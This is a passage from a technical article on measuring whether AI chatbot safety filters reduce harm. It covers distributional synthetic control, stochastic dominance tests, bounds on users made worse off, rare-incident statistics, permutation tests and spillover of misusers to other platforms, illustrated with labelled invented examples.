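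$$\int_u^1 F_{1t}^{-1}(q)\,dq\ \le\ \int_u^1 \hat F_{1t}^{-1}(q)\,dq\quad\text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Dividing both sides by 1 − u gives the average harm in the worst 1 − u of conversations.

The table applies both orderings to the filter from the opening example and to a second invented filter. For the first, the earlier month's figures serve as the counterfactual.

| Per million conversations | No filter | Opening filter | Second filter |
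|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of severity 1, 3 and 5 | 900, 90, 10 | 400, 90, 20 | 950, 60, 5 |
| Any incident | 1,000 | 510 | 1,015 |
| Severity 3 or worse | 100 | 110 | 65 |
| Severity 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Harm in the worst 20 conversations | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| Harm in the worst 100 | 320 | 340 | 240 |
| Harm in all conversations | 1,220 | 770 | 1,155 |

The opening filter fails both tests. It increases the number of incidents at severity 3 or worse, and average harm in the worst 20 conversations rises from 4 to 5. Average harm stays above the counterfactual until the group is widened to the worst 550 conversations. The second filter fails only the strict test, because it adds 15 incidents overall. This could happen if it turned dangerous answers into mildly bad ones and also annoyed a few people with needless refusals.

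Unlike first-order dominance, the weaker ordering depends on the scores given to the severity levels. A result obtained with scores of 1, 3 and 5 also holds on a steeper scale such as 1, 10 and 100, because each step up that scale counts for at least as much as before. It may not hold on a flatter one. With scores of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the second filter would raise total harm from 1,011 to 1,022.

An evaluator can weaken the ordering further by comparing average harm only within the worst shares of outcomes that are smaller than a chosen cut-off. According to *On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk* (2024), some cut-off ranks any given pair of distributions whose distribution functions cross a finite number of times. Every pair on a five-level scale meets this condition, so the evaluator must choose the cut-off before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could always pick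 one that produces a ranking.

Existing tests can also add up outcomes in the wrong order for harms. The second-order test that Gunsilius proposes starts with the lowest outcomes, as is usual for incomes, where the poorest matter most. Applied to harms, it starts with the harmless conversations. An analyst who only reversed the test's inequality would approve the opening filter, because when the worst 20 conversations are left out, observed harm in the rest is 670 points against 1,140, and the observed figure is never higher at any other cut. Entering harms as negative numbers fixes this, because the test then starts with the worst conversations.

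### What a dominance test can establish

An evaluator has to judge either ordering from samples, and most tests put the burden of proof in the wrong place for a safety claim. Gunsilius's tests take dominance as the null hypothesis, which means they treat it as true unless the data contradict it. *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (Baringhaus and Grübel, 2009) does the same with the weaker ordering. Rejecting the null shows that harm is higher somewhere than the ordering allows, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was small.

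Two papers object to reading it as proof. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) notes that some practitioners use such tests to conclude that income distributions have improved, and *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) calls the inference "simply wrong".

The econometric source for the alternative is *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008), which takes non-dominance as the null hypothesis, so that rejecting it leaves only dominance. One simple version of the test, which the paper traces to Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh, divides the difference between the two distribution functions at each level by its standard error and keeps the smallest result. The analyst concludes that one distribution dominates only if that smallest value exceeds 1.645, the usual one-sided threshold. Because every level has to pass,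 the analyst doesn't need to correct for testing several levels.

Here is a filter that reduces harm at every level. For simplicity, the last column treats both distributions as random samples of a million conversations and ignores error in the donor weights.

| Per million conversations | Without filter | With filter | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident | 1,000 | 267 | 20.6 |
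| Severity 3 or worse | 100 | 87 | 0.95 |
| Severity 5 | 10 | 7 | 0.73 |

The smallest value is 0.73, so the evaluator cannot reject non-dominance. The evaluator cannot reject dominance either, because every difference favours the filter, so a company that ran only the usual test could report that its filter had "passed". The evaluator can conclude that the filter reduced incidents overall, but the data don't settle whether it reduced harms of every severity.

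More data would help here, but not for a filter that removes mild incidents and doesn't affect serious ones. Such a filter satisfies first-order dominance, because harm is no higher at any level. But the null hypothesis of non-dominance is true if there is a tie at even one level, so the test would reject it at most about 5% of the time, even with an enormous sample. An evaluator who expects no effect on serious incidents would do better to claim a reduction in mild ones and separately set an upper bound on any rise in serious ones.

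Continuous measures, such as a harm score per user, have a more general version of this problem. Two distribution functions always meet at the ends of their range, where both are 0 or both are 1. Davidson and Duclos show that one can therefore establish dominance only over a restricted part of the range. For incomes, they justify the restriction with ethical arguments from research on poverty. An evaluator of harm has less freedom to restrict the range, because a regulator would least want to leave out the highest scores.

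Baringhaus and Grübel show that rank-based tests, such as the Wilcoxon test, are unsuitable for the weaker ordering. They give two distributions of which the first has the lower average loss whatever share of the worst losses is averaged, yet a random loss from the first exceeds one from the second about 54% of the time. With enough data, the Wilcoxon test is almost certain to reject the true claim that the first is lower. Complex sampling designs can also greatly affect standard errors, according to *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), one of the few papers to take non-dominance as the null. Sampling suspicious conversations heavily and the rest lightly, as suggested earlier, is such a design.

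If a platform monitors its harm figures continuously, repeating an ordinary test every week makes a false alarm ever more likely. Arnold and colleagues avoid this with a sequence of bets, starting from a stake of 1. At a chosen severity threshold, the stake grows when an observed case is worse than the threshold and its counterfactual partner is not, and it shrinks when the reverse is true. If dominance holds, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the platform checks. With mixture averaging and fixed weights, an analyst could supply each partner by picking a donor with probability equal to its weight and then drawing one of its conversations.

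In the baseball application, Arnold and colleagues compared how batters fared in their first and third meetings with the pitcher Blake Snell in the same game. The stake passed 100 after about 500 of the 849 pairs. That is strong evidence that batters did better somewhere on the scale at the third meeting, but it doesn't establish that they did better at every level. For a safety change, such a test would be good for detecting that harms had increased at some severity, but poor for showing that they had fallen at every severity.

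### Lower quantiles and individual users

If two users' monthly harm scores would have been 0 and 4 without the filter and are 4 and 0 with it, every quantile effect is zero, although the filter made the first user worse off. The distribution can stay the same even when most users are worse off, as when three users' severities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 3 and 1.

Distributional synthetic control does not need records that follow individuals over time, which *disco* lists as one of the method's benefits. Such records would not solve the problem here, though, because nobody can observe what a particular user would have experienced without the filter.

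Interpreting quantile effects as effects on people requires assuming rank invariance. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) defines this as the existence of a nondecreasing function that turns each person's outcome without the treatment into their outcome with it. Under this assumption, a content filter may change how much harm users suffer but not how they rank by harm, and the quantile effects have the same distribution as the individual effects. The assumption is hard to defend for a content filter because the filter is supposed to change the ranking. For example, a user who would have had the worst conversation on the platform gets a refusal and ends the month with a score of 0.

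Without rank invariance, the two distributions still put limits on the share of users who were made worse off. Let $Y_1$ be a user's harm with the filter and $Y_0$ the same user's harm without it. Then

$$\max_y\{P(Y_1>y)-P(Y_0>y)\}\ \le\ P(Y_1>Y_0)\ \le\ \min_y\{P(Y_1>y)+P(Y_0<y)\}.$$

The lower limit holds because, if more users score above y than would have without the change, at least that many extra users must have got worse. The upper limit holds because anyone who got worse either ended above y or would have been below it without the change.

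In the earlier example with five groups of users, the counterfactual scores were 1, 1, 5, 9 and 20, and the observed scores were 0, 0, 1, 6 and 24. At least 20% of users are worse off, because that share scores above 20 and nobody would have without the change. At most 40% are worse off, because nobody would have scored below 1 and only 40% now score above 1. Under rank invariance, exactly 20% are worse off, each by 4 points. But the data are equally consistent with a user scoring 24 who would have scored 1 without the change.

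These limits are Makarov bounds, which cover changes of any size. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) credits Fan and Park with introducing them to the study of treatment effects. It also notes that although the bounds are the best possible at each point taken alone, a single distribution of effects may not reach all of them at once. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that bounds of this type can still be derived when treatment was not randomly assigned. For ordered categories, *Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes* (2019) derives limits that also depend only on the two distributions, so an evaluator could use them with a severity scale.

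Information about users can considerably narrow the possible range for the share of people a treatment harms. *What's the Harm?* (2022) computes limits on this share within each group of similar people and then combines them. On a platform, these groups could be teenagers and adults.

| Users with a serious incident in the month | Without filter | With filter | Share made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
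| Teenagers | 5% | 1% | 0–1% |
| Adults | 1% | 3% | 2–3% |
| All users, ignoring age | 3% | 2% | 0–2% |
| All users, combining the two groups | 3% | 2% | 1–2% |

The overall figures satisfy dominance and are consistent with a filter that harmed nobody, but the figures by age show that the filter caused serious incidents for at least 1% of users. This calculation requires a correct counterfactual for each age group, which is a stronger requirement than a correct counterfactual for the platform as a whole.

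An analyst can also narrow the range by ruling out some combinations of outcomes. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) applied this approach to smoking during pregnancy and reduced the range for the median effect on birth weight in one group of women from 0–764 grams to 0–299 grams. For a safety change, the equivalent might be to assume that the filter never makes anyone worse off, but that would narrow the range by assuming what the analyst is trying to find out.

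Even a randomised experiment cannot remove this uncertainty. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (Du and Li, 2026) constructs confidence limits for the quantiles of individual effects that rely on random assignment alone. To test whether at most ten treated people had an effect above some size, the method assigns an unlimited effect to the ten with the largest outcomes and exactly that size to everyone else in the treated group. It then checks whether chance could still explain the gap from the control group. As the experiment grows, the limits become at least as tight as the best bounds obtainable from the two outcome distributions, but the true effects can still lie anywhere within those bounds. If a company had randomised the filter in the five-group example, it could only narrow the share made worse off to between 20% and 40%, even with unlimited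 users. A platform-wide change is not randomly assigned, so its bounds also depend on the accuracy of the synthetic counterfactual.

### When one kind of harm replaces another

A severity score also does not record the kind of harm. Suppose that without a filter, a platform would have had 50 incidents of encouragement to self-harm and 50 of fraud per million conversations, all at severity 3, and that with the filter it has 20 and 80. The severity distribution is the same, although people at risk of fraud are worse off.

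Estimating a distribution for each kind of harm would reveal this exchange, but not a change in how harms combine. If half of users suffer fraud and the other half encouragement to self-harm before the safety change, and half suffer both and half neither after it, each separate distribution stays the same. Adding the two scores with many different weights and checking every total can still miss such changes, as Guéant shows using a counterexample by Iosif Pinelis. Here is a version for six users, with numbers chosen to represent harms.

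| | Harm scores (self-harm, fraud) | Average of the joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Without filter | (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 6), and three users at (2, 2) | 3 |
| With filter | two users each at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) | 4 |

For any non-negative weights on the two harms, the weighted total with the filter is no worse in the increasing convex order. The simple sum, for example, is 6, 6, 3, 3, 3 and 3 with the filter and 6, 6, 4, 4, 4 and 0 without it. But if the harms aggravate each other, the filter can make the joint outcome worse. If a user's joint score is the larger of the two harms or, when this is higher, twice their sum minus 6, the user at (3, 3) scores 6, and the average rises from 3 to 4 with the filter. Guéant also identifies families of distributions for which checking weighted totals is enough, including bell curves with the same centre. Incident data, in which most users score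 zero, do not resemble these distributions. *Nonparametric Tests for Bivariate Stochastic Dominance without Continuity Assumptions* (2018) presents tests for two outcomes jointly, which would suit scores with many ties. They build on tests that take dominance as the null, so passing them has the limited meaning described above.

A joint evaluation also needs a joint counterfactual. *Tangential Wasserstein Projections* (Gunsilius, Hsieh and Lee, 2022) replaces the ranking used in quantile averaging with a matching. The method pairs each donor's cases with the treated unit's cases so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. If a treated case has several partners on one donor, the method averages them. A regression with the usual constraints then finds the donor weights that bring the weighted average of the partners closest to the treated cases. For example,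 equal weights would exactly match a user at (2, 1) whose partners are at (3, 0) on one donor and (1, 2) on another.

One study applied the method to Montana's 2016 expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and looked jointly at Medicaid coverage, employment, hours worked and earnings. The donors were twelve states that had never expanded the programme, and South Dakota received just over half the weight. From 2017 to 2020, coverage, earnings and hours were higher in Montana than in the synthetic Montana, while the effect on employment was much smaller. The study fitted the weights to data from 2010 to 2016, which included the year of the expansion, so it may have given too much weight to states that resembled Montana after the change.

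The method has several drawbacks for harm data. When many cases share the same scores, more than one matching can be optimal, and the solution is unique only after the analyst chooses one. Such ties are normal on a platform where nearly every conversation scores zero for every harm. Averaging matched cases also creates cases that never occurred, as quantile averaging does. For example, a severity-4 fraud incident and a severity-4 self-harm incident average to a case with severity 2 for each harm. The justification for carrying the weights forward is also narrower, because, as Gunsilius notes, far fewer transformations preserve distances between distributions when there is more than one outcome.

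The number of cases needed also grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Gunsilius and colleagues report that, without strong smoothness assumptions, the squared error of the estimated matching may shrink only as fast as $n^{-2/d}$, where n is the number of cases and d is the number of outcomes. At that rate, halving the squared error takes four times as many cases when there are four outcomes, and 32 times as many when there are ten, which is the number of harm types in the MIT tracker.

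Mixture averaging avoids the invented cases because it can pool the donors' shares in each combination of categories. Two kinds of harm scored from 0 to 5 give a manageable 36 combinations, but ten kinds give about 60 million. An evaluator would then have to choose in advance the few pairs in which the filter seems most likely to replace one harm with the other.

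## Rare severe incidents and a small number of platforms

Even with a sound measure of harm and suitable donors, chance can produce an apparent effect. A platform may have only a few severe incidents in a month, and there may be only a few platforms to compare it with. More conversations help with the shortage of incidents but not with the shortage of platforms.

### How much can twenty incidents show?

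Suppose the treated platform has 20 severity-5 incidents in the month before its filter and 10 in the month after, with the same number of conversations in each month. If incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 12 to 31 before the filter and from about 5 to 18 after it. These intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance.

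Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant, so the two months need to be compared directly. If each of the 30 incidents were equally likely to fall in either month, they would split at least as unevenly as 20 and 10 about 10% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 79% to a rise of 12%. With 40 incidents before and 20 after, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

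An evaluator needs about 47 expected severe incidents before the change to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving, and about 350 to have the same chance of detecting a 20% reduction. At a rate of 10 severe incidents per million conversations, the evaluator would have to find every severe incident among nearly 5 million conversations a month in the first case and 35 million in the second.

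These figures are optimistic if incidents come in clusters. If each successful jailbreak leads to five severe incidents, 20 incidents come from only four independent events, and the interval around 20 widens to about 5 to 51.

The counterfactual has sampling error too. Under mixture averaging with fixed weights, the variance of its severe-incident rate is

$$\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{\lambda_j}{n_j},$$

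where $\lambda_j$ is donor j's rate per million conversations and $n_j$ is its number of conversations in millions. Two equally weighted donors with a rate of 20 and a million conversations each give a standard error of 3.2 per million. If one of them has only 100,000 conversations, the standard error rises to 7.4. The fitting procedure takes no account of this, because it compares the shapes of the distributions and ignores how many cases lie behind each one.

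### Zeros, heavy tails and confidence bands

A uniform confidence band is meant to contain the entire curve of quantile effects in 95% of samples. The theory behind such bands relies on assumptions that harm data often violate. The first three assumptions in the table come from the working paper by Gunsilius, and the last comes from *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, which developed a bootstrap for the bands.

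| Condition | Purpose | Difficulty with harm data |
|---|---|---|
| Finite second moments: the average of squared harm is finite | Estimated weights approach the best weights as data accumulate | May fail for open-ended harms, such as money lost |
| Independent data across platforms in each period | Same | One jailbreak may work on several platforms |
| A smooth density, bounded away from zero | Uniform bands | Most conversations score exactly 0, and severe harm is sparse |
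| No donor's quantile function is a weighted sum of the others' | Unique weights and a valid bootstrap | Donors may have the same severity at nearly every rank |

If the share of cases with harm above y falls in proportion to $y^{-\alpha}$, the second moment of harm is finite only when α is greater than 2. Harm scored from 1 to 5 always has a finite second moment, but harm measured in dollars or in people affected may not. When the second moment is infinite, one enormous incident can determine the fit no matter how many cases the analyst collects.

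The third condition matters because the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

$$\frac{1}{f\bigl(F^{-1}(q)\bigr)}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}},$$

where f is the density and n is the number of cases. Where cases are sparse, f is small and the error is large. With α = 2.5, the standard error is about 4% of the quantile when 100 cases lie above it, 13% when ten do and 40% when only one does.

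The distribution function jumps at a score of 0, so it has no density there. Gunsilius notes that the results then apply only at ranks where every platform has a positive density. The platform with the lowest incident rate therefore limits how many ranks the results cover. If one donor has incidents in only 0.02% of its conversations, the theory covers at most the top 0.02% of ranks, even if the treated platform has incidents in 0.1%.

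A five-level severity scale is discrete, so it has no density. For discrete outcomes, Gunsilius gives a separate test of whether the observed and counterfactual distributions are equal. Its error shrinks more slowly than in the continuous case, and the standard bootstrap does not work, so the analyst has to simulate the test's distribution. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* reports bootstrap bands for job titles as well as tenure, but its proof covers only quantile averaging of continuous outcomes. In its simulations, nominal 95% bands contained the whole true curve in 91–92% of samples. The simulations covered only the 10th to 90th percentiles, so they provide no evidence about the top 0.1%.

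A synthetic control can fit badly at the top even when the data don't have these problems. To illustrate the method, Gunsilius treated Michigan as if it had undergone a change and matched its 2013 distribution of family income from wages to those of the other 49 states and the District of Columbia. The synthetic Michigan fitted everywhere except at the highest quantile. The 99% confidence intervals were so narrow that they were hard to tell apart from the estimated line. A poor fit at the highest quantile may not matter much for incomes, but a platform's incidents lie at the top of its distribution.

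### Where the grid points fall

The disco command fits the weights on 1,000 points and uses its default grid of 100 points only to report results, according to *disco*. Fitting on 1,000 points eases the problem described earlier but does not solve it. If 0.1% of conversations contain an incident, only about one of those points falls where harm is above zero, and one informative point cannot determine the weights of six donors.

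The companion R package draws its ranks at random, so its results depend on the random seed. With 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that none of them falls among the incidents. Two analysts using the same data but different seeds could get very different weights, and both would report an excellent fit.

Starting the range at q = 0.998, as suggested earlier, puts about half of the 1,000 points on incidents. If there are 10 severity-5 incidents per million conversations, about five points fall on severity-5 incidents. A finer grid would put more points on the same ten incidents without adding information about them.

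The range of q must start low enough that every platform still scores 0 there. Suppose one platform has severity-1 incidents in 0.1% of conversations and another in 0.05%. Both have a severity of 1 above q = 0.9995, so a range that starts there makes them look identical, although one has twice as many incidents. At the other end, if harm has no maximum, the proof for the bands holds only if the range stops short of q = 1, which leaves out the worst cases.

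The choice of quantile range can also change the result. In the Microsoft study, the permutation test (explained below) gave a p-value of 0.06 for tenure, and 0.03 when the researchers used only the quantiles above the median. With 32 firms, that is a move from second place to first for Microsoft. An evaluator should choose the range using data from before the safety change, and also report the result for the full range.

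### Extrapolating beyond the worst recorded case

For harms without a maximum, extreme-value methods estimate quantiles beyond the worst case on record. Let Q(p) be the level of harm that a share p of cases exceeds. *Causality and extremes* (2024), an overview of these methods, describes how to start from a moderately rare share τ and extrapolate to a much rarer p:

$$Q(p)\approx Q(\tau)\left(\frac{\tau}{p}\right)^{\xi}.$$

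The extreme value index, ξ, measures how heavy the tail is and equals 1/α in the earlier notation. If one conversation in 10,000 causes a loss above $10,000 and ξ is 0.4, about one in a million causes a loss above $63,000. With 100 cases in the tail, a standard estimate of ξ has a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.48, so the one-in-a-million loss could be between $44,000 and $91,000.

*Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) assumes a regular tail to estimate treatment effects at quantiles beyond the data. *Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects under Endogeneity* (2024) makes the same assumption because ordinary estimates behave poorly at quantiles close to 0 or 1. The gain in precision comes from assuming that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the worst observed case, where there are no data to check it.

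These methods need one index for outcomes with the treatment and another for outcomes without it. After a platform-wide change, the second index has to come from the donors, and the donor with the heaviest tail dominates the counterfactual at sufficiently rare losses. Suppose donor A has an index of 0.4 and 95% of the weight, donor B has an index of 0.8 and 5% of the weight, and both have the same one-in-10,000 loss. Under quantile averaging, B accounts for 5% of the counterfactual loss at that level, 25% at one in a million and 68% at one in 100 million. A small error in B's weight could therefore determine the conclusion about the worst harms.

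The extrapolation can also depend on where the scale starts. Adding the same constant to every outcome should not change a treatment effect, but if the two indices differ, the formula multiplies that constant by different amounts and the estimated effect changes. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) proposes an estimator that avoids this problem.

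A safety change may alter the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which uses extreme-value theory to predict rare model outputs, warns that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. It also suggests testing how well each fitted tail matches the data and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. Adaptation is especially likely after a new filter is introduced, so the tail in the first week may be a poor guide to later months. Extrapolation helps little on a five-level severity scale, because no incident can score above 5 and the uncertainty is about how many incidents reach that level.

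### Ranking the treated platform among its donors

An analyst can use a permutation test on the donors to judge whether an effect is unusually large. The analyst pretends that each donor in turn made the safety change, builds a synthetic version of that donor from other platforms, and measures the distance between its actual and synthetic distributions after the date of the change. If the real change had an effect, the treated platform should be among those with the largest distances.

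Some platforms are hard to match even before the change. *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution* therefore divides each platform's typical distance after the change by its typical distance before it. If $r_1$ is this ratio for the treated platform and J is the number of donors, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1}\mathbf 1\{r_j\ge r_1\}.$$

Here is an invented example with six donors.

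| Platform | Distance before | Distance after | Ratio | Severe incidents per million, actual minus synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −9 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −3 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | +12 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | +8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +1 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −2 |
| F | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −5 |

Platform B has the largest distance after the change, but it also fitted badly before it. The treated platform has the largest ratio, so p is 1/7, or 0.14. This is the smallest p-value possible with six donors, however large the effect. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 donors, and there are hardly that many comparable AI platforms.

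Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, warn against the common shortcut of leaving the treated platform out of the count and declaring significance whenever it ranks first. With seven platforms, this produces a false positive one time in seven, rather than the one in twenty expected of a test at the 5% level. Their alternative leaves out two units at a time, which gives a finer scale of p-values. In simulations with 30 US states, its false-positive rate stayed below the chosen 2% level. But with seven platforms, the proven upper limit on that rate for a test at the 5% level is still one in seven, so the method doesn't remove the need for more donors.

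The test also assumes that every platform was equally likely to make the change, but companies with bad records are more likely to add filters. If the treated platform was twice as likely to make it as each of the six donors, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/7 to 2/8, or 0.25. Lei and Sudijono show how to check this assumption using California's tobacco programme, for which their test gave a p-value of 0.024. That result could lose significance at the 5% level if states' chances of adopting the programme differed from an equal chance by a factor of about 1.4.

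Platforms must also be comparable in other ways. *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023) shows that these tests are valid only under a symmetry restriction on the units. A platform with one severe incident a month has much noisier distances than one with a hundred. Many small donors can therefore hide a real effect on a large platform, and a small treated platform may rank first by chance.

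A distance is never negative, so it is the same whether a filter lowers harm by 1 point at every rank or raises it by 1 point. An evaluator testing for a reduction should choose a signed measure in advance, such as the last column of the table. The treated platform then ranks first, because no donor had a larger fall in severe incidents. By absolute size it would rank second, behind B, where severe incidents rose. With a signed measure, a donor's increase in harm doesn't count against the filter, but the smallest possible p-value is still 1/7.

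When a test finds no significant effect, the spread of the false effects shows how large an effect it could have missed. In the Microsoft study, the return-to-office mandate appeared to lower the monthly rate at which staff left by about 1.2 percentage points (p = 0.219), while the actual rate was only about 1.6%. The false effects varied so much across the donors that the researchers could rule out only effects larger than about 1.5 points, so the result was compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

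### Shocks to a whole platform

The bootstrap in disco resamples cases within each platform and month, refits the weights and recalculates the effect. It does this 300 times by default. The variation across repetitions shows how much the estimate depends on which cases happened to occur. For the longest-serving quarter of Microsoft's staff, the estimated effect was −54.8 days, with a 95% interval from −102 to −7.

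Resampling incidents cannot show how much a platform's incident rate varies because of shocks that affect the whole platform, such as a jailbreak, a new model or a news story that brings in vulnerable users. Every resample comes from the same month and contains the same shock, so the interval leaves out this variation. Suppose such shocks typically move a platform's incident rate up or down by 20% from month to month, and the donors do not share them. With 10,000 incidents, sampling error is only 1%, and the bootstrap interval extends about 2% either side of the estimate. Even if the counterfactual were perfect except for the shock, a filter that did nothing would appear to have a significant effect about 92% of the time. With only 20 incidents, the interval is much wider and the false-positive rate is about 14%. More data therefore leads to more false positives, because the interval shrinks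 while the shocks stay the same size.

The bootstrap also fails when a severity level has no incidents. If no severity-5 incident occurred in a month, none appears in any resample, so the bootstrap interval for the expected number runs from 0 to 0. The Poisson interval runs from 0 to 3.7.

The permutation test includes platform-wide shocks, because the donors' false effects contain them. An analyst with few donors can get further evidence by assigning false dates to the treated platform's change, as in Wied's test. With 12 months of data from before the change, the analyst could fit the weights to the first six months and predict the seventh, then refit to the first seven and predict the eighth, and so on. The weights for each prediction must be fitted only to earlier months, because including the predicted month would make the error look too small.

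Suppose the six false effects are +2, −3, +1, −4, +3 and −1 severe incidents per million, and the estimate after the real change is −9. The estimate is more than twice the size of the largest false effect, which suggests that ordinary monthly variation does not explain it. If one of the false effects had been −10, the estimate would be weak evidence. Even with the original numbers, the p-value is at best 1/7 because there are only seven months to rank, and this holds only if the months are interchangeable. An analyst could also assign false dates to the donors, but results from the same month are not independent because platforms share some shocks. False dates close to the real one may also pick up a gradual rollout of the filter.

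### What large samples can guarantee

Real platforms never match their synthetic versions exactly. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2022) found in *Asymptotic Properties of the Synthetic Control Method* that an imperfect fit generally biases the estimate from ordinary synthetic control. They also found that as the number of months before the change grows, the method's squared prediction error approaches the lowest that any weighted average of the donors could achieve.

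Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Distributional Synthetic Controls*, prove a similar result for quantile averaging. It requires many cases on each platform, but the number of earlier months can stay fixed. Let $R(w)$ be the average squared 2-Wasserstein distance, after the change, between the true counterfactual and the synthetic distribution with weights w. Then

$$\frac{R(\hat w)}{\min_w R(w)}\to 1.$$

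The estimated weights thus become as good as the best possible weights, but even those may be poor. The weights in an earlier example that left a gap of 2 points between the treated platform and its worse donor would satisfy this theorem. The result also assumes that any set of weights fits about equally well before and after the change, apart from the effect of the change itself, and observing more incidents cannot verify this assumption.

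Another condition is difficult to meet when most conversations are harmless. If J is the number of donors, g is the smallest average squared gap in an earlier month, and M is the number of ranks at which the analyst compares the platforms, then $J^2/(g\sqrt M)$ must approach zero. The researchers increase M in proportion to the number of cases on the smallest platform. In the earlier example where quantile averaging produced 10 severity-5 incidents per million instead of 20, g was 0.000125 because nearly all conversations matched at severity 0. With two donors and a million ranks, the expression equals 32. The theorem gives no threshold for a finite sample, and the value depends on the severity scale, but 32 is not close to zero.

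A second theorem concerns the weights themselves. Their distance from the best weights is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{g_{\text{before}}}+\sqrt{g_{\text{after}}}+\frac{J}{M^{1/4}},$$

where the first two terms measure the unavoidable misfit before and after the change. The bound reaches zero only if both kinds of misfit vanish, so the theorem does not guarantee that more data will produce the right weights when the donors cannot match the treated platform. The last term also grows with the number of donors. Going from six donors to the 19 needed for a p-value of 0.05 would take about 100 times as many cases to keep that term the same.

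## Users who move to a comparison platform

Every estimate so far relies on the assumption that the safety change doesn't affect the donors. Economists call such an effect a spillover. Spillovers are plausible among AI services because a person refused by one chatbot can open another in seconds.

Suppose a filter lowers severe incidents from 10 to 8 per million conversations only because it drives away the users responsible for the other two. They move to the only donor platform, which is the same size, and severe incidents there rise from 10 to 12. An analyst who compares 8 with 12 reports an effect of −4, but the effect on the treated platform is −2 and the effect across both platforms is zero.

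Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, give the general rule. If the weights would otherwise have reproduced the treated platform's counterfactual, then

$$\hat\theta=\theta-\sum_j w_j\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, θ is the true effect on the treated platform and $\gamma_j$ is the spillover on donor j. In the example, −2 − (1 × 2) = −4. With a weight of 0.25, the same donor would have added only half a point to the apparent benefit.

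The platforms' relative size also matters, because the same two incidents change the rate far more on a small platform than on a large one.

| Size of the donor | Donor's rate after the filter | Estimated effect | Effect on the treated platform | Change in incidents across both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the treated platform | 10.2 | −2.2 | −2 | 0 |
| Equal | 12 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| One tenth of the treated platform | 30 | −22 | −2 | 0 |

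If the donor is very large, the estimate for the treated platform stays nearly right, but a rise from 10 to 10.2 is too small to notice, so the analyst would probably miss that the harm had moved. The analyst would probably also miss this if users went to a service outside the donor pool, such as a model they run on their own computers. The estimate of −2 would then be exactly right for the platform even though no harm had been prevented.

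Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, explain why this can bias synthetic control more than it biases a simple average of the donors. Synthetic control gives the most weight to the donors that most resemble the treated platform, and a chatbot's users would probably find these the easiest substitutes. If a donor with a weight of 0.7 receives both incidents, the bias is 1.4 per million, compared with 0.5 in an equal average of four donors.

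An evaluator who doesn't know how much harm moved can report how the estimated effects depend on that amount. Suppose there is one donor, the same size as the treated platform, and the estimate is −4. If no harm moved, the effect on the treated platform and the effect on total harm are both −4. If half of the incidents that disappeared from the treated platform reappeared on the donor, the effect on the treated platform is −2.7 and the total effect is −1.3. If all of them reappeared there, the effect on the treated platform is −2 and the total effect is zero.

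The bias can also make a filter look worse than it is. If refusals mainly drive people with harmless requests to a donor platform, the treated platform's rate of harm per conversation rises and the donor's falls, because those harmless conversations now count toward the donor's total instead.

### Why the worst harms suffer most

Someone who makes an offensive request on a whim may not mind being refused, but someone who came to the platform for prohibited output has a reason to look for another one. A few such people can account for a large share of the worst incidents. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found this kind of concentration among people who upload models for making deepfakes of real people. A core group was highly active, and one user had uploaded 975 of the models.

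In the next example, two platforms of equal size start with the same incidents. One platform's filter blocks nothing, but half of its heaviest misusers leave for the other platform, which is the only donor.

| Incidents per million conversations | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each platform before the filter | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Of these, caused by heavy misusers | 40 | 20 | 8 |
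| Treated platform after | 880 | 80 | 6 |
| Donor after | 920 | 100 | 14 |
| True effect on the treated platform | −20 (−2%) | −10 (−11%) | −4 (−40%) |
| Estimated effect | −40 (−4%) | −20 (−22%) | −8 (−80%) |

Percentages are shares of the figure before the filter. The estimate is twice the true effect at every severity. This hardly matters at severity 1, but it turns a 40% fall into an 80% one at severity 5. The treated platform also passes the strict test of stochastic dominance, with the largest improvement among the worst harms. The total number of incidents across the two platforms is the same as before at every severity, even though an evaluator would hope for these results from a good filter.

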